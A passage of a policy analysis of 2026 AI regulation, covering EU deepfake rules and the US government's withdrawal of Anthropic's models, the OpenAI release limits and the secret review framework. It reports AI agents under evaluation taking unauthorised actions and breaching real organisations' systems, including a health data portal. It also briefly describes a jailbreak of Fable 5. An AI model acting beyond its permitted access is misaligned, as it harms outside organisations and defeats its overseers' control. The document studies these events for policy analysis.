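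National regulators and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Testing before release is left to the company. Enforcement will be uneven at first. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed their regulators 15 months after the deadline, and that the appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, which may well achieve more than testing the apps one by one.

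### Labels

A second European rule requires companies that offer AI systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The maximum fine is lower than for the ban, at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

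Checking whether an AI-generated image carries a label is easy, but a useful test has to do more. Testers could generate 1,000 images, count how many carry a readable mark, and count again after cropping, compressing and screenshotting them, as happens to pictures online. They should also run the detector on real photographs. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, a platform that checks a million real photographs a day will flag 10,000 of them as fake.

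Even a label that survives all this has limited uses. It can help a newspaper or a court decide whether a picture is genuine, but a fake nude still humiliates the person in it when everyone knows it's fake. Labelling text may not reduce its influence either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. People who want to deceive can also use a tool that adds no label, and if the public gets used to labels, an unlabelled fake may look more trustworthy.

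### The free-speech objection

When a government tests a model for false statements about politics, officials have to decide what is false, and some of the statements will be about the officials themselves. This objection doesn't apply to tests for hacking. India's short-lived permission rule followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister, and China's filing system shows how far content review can go.

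Making the review voluntary doesn't remove the danger. A developer that sells to the government, or fears its other powers, might soften its model's answers about a minister without being asked. The public wouldn't know, because it would never see the earlier version. US courts are also very reluctant to let officials block speech before publication, but it is unsettled how far that protection extends to an AI model's output.

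Musk made a version of this objection in January, when he complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship". The argument is poor in that case, because a tester can check whether Grok will turn a woman's holiday photograph into a fake nude without judging her opinions or those Grok expresses. The test measures what the product does to a person, and the result does not depend on which party is in power.

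Deepfakes can also affect the free speech of the people they depict. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that sexualised deepfakes have a "silencing effect" that keeps women out of public life. The brief supported the European ban for this reason, but warned that careless drafting could also ban legitimate uses.

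This reply doesn't work as well for political deepfakes. A fake video of a prime minister resigning could be satire on a comedy programme and fraud in a message to currency traders. If a product refused to make any fake videos of politicians, the tester wouldn't have to judge opinions, but this would also block a lot of satire.

Testers can measure how much a model changes people's opinions without deciding who is right, especially if they use positions from both sides, as Hackenburg's team did. They can also check whether the model argues equally well for each side. But persuading people isn't wrong in itself, and models persuade largely by making many factual claims, so a government that capped persuasiveness would partly be limiting how much evidence a model could give. It would be safer for officials to publish the scores than to base release decisions on them.

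Accuracy tests require someone to decide what is true, so a government should probably limit its tests to questions with an official answer. It could ask a model for the date of the next election, the address of a polling station and the documents a voter has to bring. Every political party should want a model to get these right, and testers could repeat the questions in the week before the vote.

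## What happened when the US government acted on these concerns in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take two new models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Officials then finished a framework for handling future models but didn't publish it, and in September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reporters got much of this from unnamed sources, so the table separates those claims from what officials, companies or letters confirm.

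| Date in 2026 | Event | Confirmed | Known only from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The restriction and its legal grounds | Most of what prompted it |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for selected organisations | The return and its terms | How the talks went |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol | The government's request | Which offices made it |
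| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | The decision and Anthropic's promises | Little of importance |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens Sol to the public | The release | The government's go-ahead |
| July | White House role in choosing trusted partners | A denial that it approves releases | That partner lists would need its approval |
| 3 August | Framework complete | Its completion | Its contents |
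| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord | Signatories and main points | Nothing important |
| 3 December | Companies accept deadlines under the accord | The deadlines | Nothing important |

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards and passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to defenders in Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

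At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard published its account in *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

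Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios also reported that officials had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) offers another explanation, that officials may have feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. This would fit the legal grounds Lutnick cited better than a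 jailbreak does, but it comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised that concern.

### Did the government have a test result?

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave the fullest official account in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, the testing centre. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said the law didn't require them to.

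The government doesn't appear to have published that evaluation, and Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is hard to reconcile with the directive. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, Lutnick acted despite a favourable view from his own testers. But only Anthropic has reported that view, and it didn't say when CAISI formed it. Testers could also consider the safeguards strong but the remaining risk too high for such a capable model.

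The US government and UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours testing, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. The US government then acted on something a private company found after this testing.

Finding a jailbreak didn't necessarily mean the review had failed, since Anthropic had said at launch that some would probably turn up. But nobody had settled how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government should withdraw a model.

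Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

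Anthropic had an interest in this result, though Alex Stamos, who reviewed the Amazon research separately, also found no added risk. The government's best reply would be that the comparison only shows this demonstration was easy. A method that gets past the safeguards to find simple flaws in one program might also find serious ones in another. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's special abilities, but officials have published nothing that would let outsiders check that claim.

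### Using export law on a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for exports that might not otherwise require one. The law firm Mayer Brown described his legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published by Mondaq. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

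To apply these powers to Fable 5, the department had to treat the model itself as a controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never done that before. A rule from January 2025 covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

The department also had to treat remote access as an export, because a customer abroad who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights. But its export office had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the office's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the office power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the office lacked that power.

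Finally, Lutnick used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to restrict every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for such a broad restriction. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, also describes the controls as "unprecedented" (Egan 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

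Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Because the department withdrew the controls within weeks, the courts may never decide whether it did. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a deeper problem. Officials designed export controls for things that cross a border, but these models stay in the United States and people abroad use them through the cloud.

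### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

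The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted any filter.

The administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, Axios reports. Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. People familiar with the June talks told Wingrove and Metz that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Without published evidence about the jailbreak, officials can't easily show that the quarrel had no influence, though none of this proves that they acted out of spite.

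Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on 30 June Lutnick announced that the bureau had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and withdrawn the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

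In return, according to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic wasn't in a strong position to refuse because its main product had just been switched off.

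### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other by the president's science adviser, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, although it had earlier reported that officials tried to stop Anthropic's release.

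OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. It wrote that it had previewed the models for officials and was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean OpenAI merely told officials who the partners were, but O'Brien reported that only about 20 customers the administration had approved could use Sol. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI didn't name the customers.

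OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools. The government published no test result and, unlike in Anthropic's case, nobody reported a particular jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the "long-term default".

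OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick about the release two days before the launch. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after 13 days, and Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the wider release.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Executive Order 14409 lets developers work with the government to choose which organisations get a model early, but does not specify who makes the final decision. Before 2026, developers made this choice themselves. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that an unnamed source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models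 early.

A White House official, speaking to CNBC, denied that the government approves model releases and said that companies take part voluntarily, The Next Web reports. According to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, the official also said that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because the official was talking about releases and CNBC's source about the list of early users. A company could be free to launch a model whenever it liked and still need permission to give a particular bank early access. But the denial doesn't describe what happened in June, when Lutnick attached a list of permitted users to a legally binding letter.

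### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework for reviewing new models was complete, but gave no details. White House staff went over it with companies the next day. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

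Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes leaked parts of the framework, which gives the government 30 days to review a model before release. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so no single agency would control the review. These precautions are sensible, but they concern how the model is handled. The leaked details don't include what results would worry officials or how officials would respond.

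People who spoke to reporters also said the list of trusted institutions would stay secret, according to The San Juan Daily Star. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the framework as a way to strengthen national security and cement "American AI dominance". She gave no reason in her statement for keeping the list secret.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. They complained that officials had shown the framework mostly to large companies.

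Outsiders also didn't know whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, including allies. It evidently hasn't stopped all sharing, since UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, more than three months after officials finished the framework.

### Does the system amount to licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company must get the government's permission before it sells a product. Trump's order says it creates no such system. Adam Conner argues in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), that the administration has built a licensing system in practice. His open questions include which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Axios had already written in June, in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), that Lutnick's controls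 effectively created a licensing regime.

For 18 days in June, Lutnick's letter required a licence for Anthropic's two models and threatened penalties. The best evidence that the threat outlasted the letter is Kessler's reply to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that hears this from the official in charge of export controls may reasonably doubt that the framework is voluntary.

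The government's later role is less clear. When OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions in September, it cited its own "Critical" rating for the model. Officials may have asked for some of the limits, but no public document appears to show that they did. No company seems to have reported another order like the one in June.

Conner's phrase therefore fits June better than what came later. The government has blocked a model and said it could do so again, which gives companies good reason to ask first. But they still have no published criteria, deadline or way to appeal, all of which an ordinary licensing system would provide. Hoefer warns that individual decisions like the June letter can add up to an unwritten rule. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

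Anthropic's view is closer to the administration's than their dispute suggests. In its protest on 12 June, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to create that power, with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitment is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards.

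The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for some of this work, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
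| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord leaves most of the checking to the companies. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the White House hasn't said what happens if the auditor finds a serious problem or a company misses a deadline. But an auditor who stays with a company all year could examine changes made after a model's release, which the June interventions didn't do.

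### Did the delays help defenders?

The best argument for delaying a model's release is that it gives defenders a head start on fixing flaws. Sol's 13-day preview could have given them one if its roughly 20 customers included makers of widely used software. But neither OpenAI nor the government named the customers or published how many flaws they fixed, so outsiders can't tell how much the preview helped.

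For its first two weeks, the Anthropic directive took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant for. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Anthropic's older models kept working, so defenders still had some AI help. Supporters of the directive can fairly reply that the framework wasn't finished in June and that a government facing a new danger may have to use whatever power it has. That would justify a short emergency measure, but it doesn't explain why the government still hasn't published its evidence months after Anthropic fixed the problem.

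Officials have a reason to keep some details of the finding secret, since a working jailbreak would help attackers. But without revealing the method, they could publish how severe the finding was, which models they compared Fable 5 with, and whether CAISI recommended the directive. Anthropic described the finding in about this much detail in June.

### Large companies and foreign competitors

In May, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). It is hard to approve about 20 customers for a new model without picking some winners and losers, because a security company on the list gets weeks to build products with a tool its competitors can't use. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts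 Democrat, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or process.

Secret rules also favour the developers who have read them. The administration could reasonably answer that, for now, only a few companies build models capable enough to need review, so it had little reason to invite the others. But a smaller developer whose next model might need review has to know the rules before it plans a launch. It may also need more help with a review than OpenAI does, because it has fewer lawyers and security staff.

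Critics also worry that delays help China. Stamos said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the action against Anthropic was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". After the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead, Reporter.gr wrote. Trump said in early August that "we have to be careful in both ways", according to TechCentral.ie.

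The delays were short. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and Sol's public release came 13 days after its preview began. UK AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a delay of two or three weeks uses up only a small part of that lead.

Unpredictability could do more damage. A hospital in Canada that builds its software on an American model now knows that the US government can cut off its access on a Friday evening without giving a reason. An open-weight Chinese model may be less capable, but nobody can switch it off remotely. The US government could reduce this damage without giving up its powers by publishing its grounds for withdrawing a model and how much notice customers would normally get.

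### What part did biological risk play?

The public record does not show that any of these decisions depended on biological risk. Amazon's report on Fable 5 concerned software flaws. Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter and later mentioned only the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. One of the two offices that reportedly asked OpenAI to limit Sol is a cybersecurity office. The order behind the August framework bases its threshold only on cyber ability.

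Officials could have raised the risk of biological misuse. Anthropic had thought it serious enough to block such questions in Fable 5, and OpenAI promoted Sol as good at biology as well as coding and cybersecurity. CAISI may have tested whether the two models could help with biological weapons, since that is part of its job, but no published result or press report connects any such tests to a restriction or a release.

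In the plans of 3 December, the White House named biosecurity and cybersecurity among the critical areas that the companies' internal controls should cover, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). But in the passage Reuters quoted, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes a model acting on its own, not a person asking a chatbot for help growing a virus. The companies have until 31 December to announce how they will introduce the controls.

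## Does government access create security risks of its own?

Government access does create security risks, but their seriousness depends largely on arrangements the US government hasn't published. A review gives more people access to a model that may be dangerous, often in a version with reduced safeguards. In the United States, one of the reviewing agencies also breaks into foreign networks, and the main civilian testing centre is small and increasingly close to the White House. Tests can also harm outsiders by accident. In September 2026, the White House reportedly tried to make British testers wait their turn.

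### Theft and leaks

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a thief could steal from a reviewer. Nobody can switch off or monitor a stolen copy, and a copy with reduced safeguards would save the thief the work of removing the refusals. Testers who only send requests to the developer's servers don't hold the weights, but they still collect successful jailbreaks, records of simulated attacks and descriptions of flaws in real software, which could also be stolen.

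The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. A rival developer that obtained the answers could learn a lot without stealing the model.

The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created may be an even more attractive target. According to the White House's text of the order, its job includes finding and validating software flaws and coordinating repairs. Until the flaws are repaired, its records would in effect list ways to break into the affected computers, and a thief could use them without running an AI model.

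The Washington Times (2017) reported that the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used on a large scale in the United States and abroad. Those tools weren't AI models, and nobody appears to have reported the theft of a frontier model from a government tester. Still, the loss shows that secrecy rules and expert staff don't guarantee that secrets stay safe.

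Trump's order addresses the problem through its conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted in June that officials still had to develop the specific terms. The leaked parts of the framework include a secure environment, restricted access and logs of every user, which suggests that officials took the problem seriously. Logs can help identify a leaker and may deter one, but they can't reverse the theft of a model's weights.

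Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The shorter period leaves less time for theft only if testers delete what they hold when it ends. The order contains no instructions about copies, test records or jailbreaks after the 30 days, though the unpublished framework may.

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would avoid much of the risk, but the developer could then see the government's classified test questions as they arrived. One side therefore has to trust the other with its secrets, unless they build a facility in which neither can copy what the other brings.

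Developers are also targets for spies whether or not they take part in a review, and the government may be able to help them. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. A company that accepts this help could be safer overall, even after showing the NSA an unreleased model. But Trump also told agencies in the memorandum to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Giving a large workforce access to a model for years probably adds more risk than letting a few testers use it for a month.

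### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA, which collects intelligence from foreign communications and also protects American systems, decides which models the order covers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The NSA also has close ties to military hacking. In Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026), Keith Alexander recalls the defence secretary telling him to set up a new command after Russian malware was found on a classified system in 2008. The command combined the NSA's intelligence powers with the military's power to conduct operations. Alexander and his three successors at the event each led both organisations.

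If a model finds a new browser flaw during testing, the NSA could tell the browser's maker, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign target. The Congressional Research Service describes the review period as time for agencies to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses.

The NSA reportedly already uses a frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. It isn't clear whether the engineers take part in active operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, after the White House imposed limits.

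These reports show that the NSA wants such models for offence, but not that it has used a pre-release review to get them. The Mythos arrangement came through direct dealings with Anthropic. The order's list of requirements includes "use", so a developer could insist on terms that restrict a reviewed model to testing, but outsiders don't know whether any developer has done so.

The NSA may also have a conflict of interest over when trusted partners get a new model. This is an inference from the agency's duties, and no one has documented it. Suppose the NSA uses the model to find flaws it would like to exploit. Partners with the same model would probably find and fix some of those flaws, so the NSA has a reason to want them to wait. Its director also decides whether the model falls under the review at all.

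The best reply is that hacking ability is hard to judge without hackers, and the NSA employs many of the government's best. It knows from experience which defences stop real intruders, and much of that knowledge is classified. It also has to defend military networks that run the same commercial software as everyone else, so leaving flaws unfixed puts those networks at risk too. Both points are good reasons to involve the NSA, but weaker reasons to let its director make the final decision.

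### Does the government have to disclose the flaws it finds?

The United States has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has existed in some form since 2008. The government published its current charter in November 2017. The process begins when the government learns of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known, according to the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*.

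The agency that discovers the flaw sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA, and a board then discusses it. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists board members from the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, among others. They have five days, according to Gizmodo, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. They weigh the needs of defence, intelligence, law enforcement, business and foreign relations, as the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017) explains.

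Officials should disclose a flaw by default and keep it secret only if they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. If the board votes to disclose, the government tells the product's maker within seven business days when possible. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, officials review the decision every year. They can also choose a middle option, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting the government's own use of it.

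Whether the process covers flaws found by AI has to be inferred, because its charter predates today's models and Trump's 2026 order doesn't mention it. The charter's opening section covers flaws the government learns of and makes no exception for those found by AI. The table applies that wording to cases that AI testing could produce. No official ruling on these cases appears to be public.

| How someone finds the flaw | Does the process apply? | Basis |
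|---|---|---|
| A government tester uses a model to find a flaw in a commercial product | Probably | Inference: the government has learned of a new flaw |
| A developer finds it and tells the government under a confidentiality agreement | Possibly not | Inference from an exception for partner agreements |
| The clearinghouse finds it | Probably, though the order already directs it towards repair | Inference: the order doesn't mention the process |
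| A developer finds it and tells only the product's maker | No | The government doesn't know about the flaw |
| A tester finds a jailbreak of the AI model itself | Unclear | The charter covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", which may or may not include a trained refusal that fails |

The exception for partner agreements is the biggest worry. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in 2017 that agencies need not submit flaws covered by such agreements or by sensitive operations, according to Threatpost. The details are classified, according to an assessment published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump's order calls for nondisclosure terms to protect AI developers, and those terms could conceivably take a flaw out of the process. The developers could prevent this by including a requirement in the agreement that any flaw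 found in another company's product be reported to that company within a fixed number of days.

The number of flaws to review is another problem. Through most of 2025, reported AI-discovered flaws numbered in the single or double digits, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, but one model released in February 2026 found more than 500. Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If the board spent 15 minutes on each of 2,000 flaws, it would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. It could save time by grouping similar flaws or disclosing nearly all of them.

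AI also strengthens the case for disclosure. A secret flaw is useful to the NSA only until others find it, and if an American model can find it today, an open-weight model may be able to within months. The government would then have left American hospitals exposed for a brief advantage.

Private companies now face similar choices. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the government's process. Anthropic's motives are simpler because it doesn't collect foreign intelligence, but it can change its rules at any time. The government can too, because its process is a policy and not a law. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) warned that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen".

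### Harm from the tests themselves

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI each disclosed that models under cyber evaluation had reached the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents had also reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, Australian officials revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

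UK AISI's disclosure is the most relevant because the tester was a government body. In its late-July tests, models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Such actions don't necessarily harm anyone outside the test, but at that rate staff would have to investigate about 80 of every 1,000 similar runs.

Good capability testing requires some of the conditions that make accidents more likely, such as weakened safeguards, powerful tools and long periods without human help. Cutting the model off from the internet, as the institute did for Zero Energy, removes much of the danger, but it also makes the test less like real use, since most deployed agents can go online.

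Testers can also miss an accident if they look only at the final score. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that an agent, such as one booking a flight, can appear to have solved a task correctly despite making a huge mistake along the way. In a cyber test, the mistake could be an intrusion into the wrong organisation, so someone has to watch the test as it runs.

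On 20 October the NSA, CAISSI, CISA and other agencies issued guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. It contains ten practices to help organisations prepare for, detect, contain and report cases in which an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user didn't intend (NSA, 2026). The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices but don't require them to. By contrast, Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. It isn't clear whether government testers have to report their own incidents.

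The executive order may offer little help to people harmed by a test. Its access terms mainly protect the developer's secrets, though "cybersecurity" could include keeping a model contained. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital damaged by a federal test would have to rely on some other law.

Most of these accidents happened at companies, which would run such tests with or without a government review. If a model didn't leave its test environment while specialists were watching, it might later do something similar for a customer who wasn't. That is a strong reason to test models somewhere, but it doesn't mean every agency should repeat every dangerous test. Each repeat could cause another accident, so governments should share results when they can and run their own tests only for questions that nobody has answered.

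### A small testing centre close to the White House

A weak review can also create a security risk if officials or the public trust a model because the government has tested it. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. A laboratory trial big enough to detect a doubling in novices' success at biology might cost about $8 million, most of CAISI's annual budget.

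The centre's funding hasn't grown with its work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew what the centre needed.

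The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, then became acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

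Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The halt can't have been complete, because the centre and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But without regular publication, outsiders can't check the centre's methods or tell whether its findings influenced a release.

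The American centre may contribute less than its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The American testers may have found flaws that they or the companies kept secret, so this doesn't prove that their work was poor. Transformer also describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

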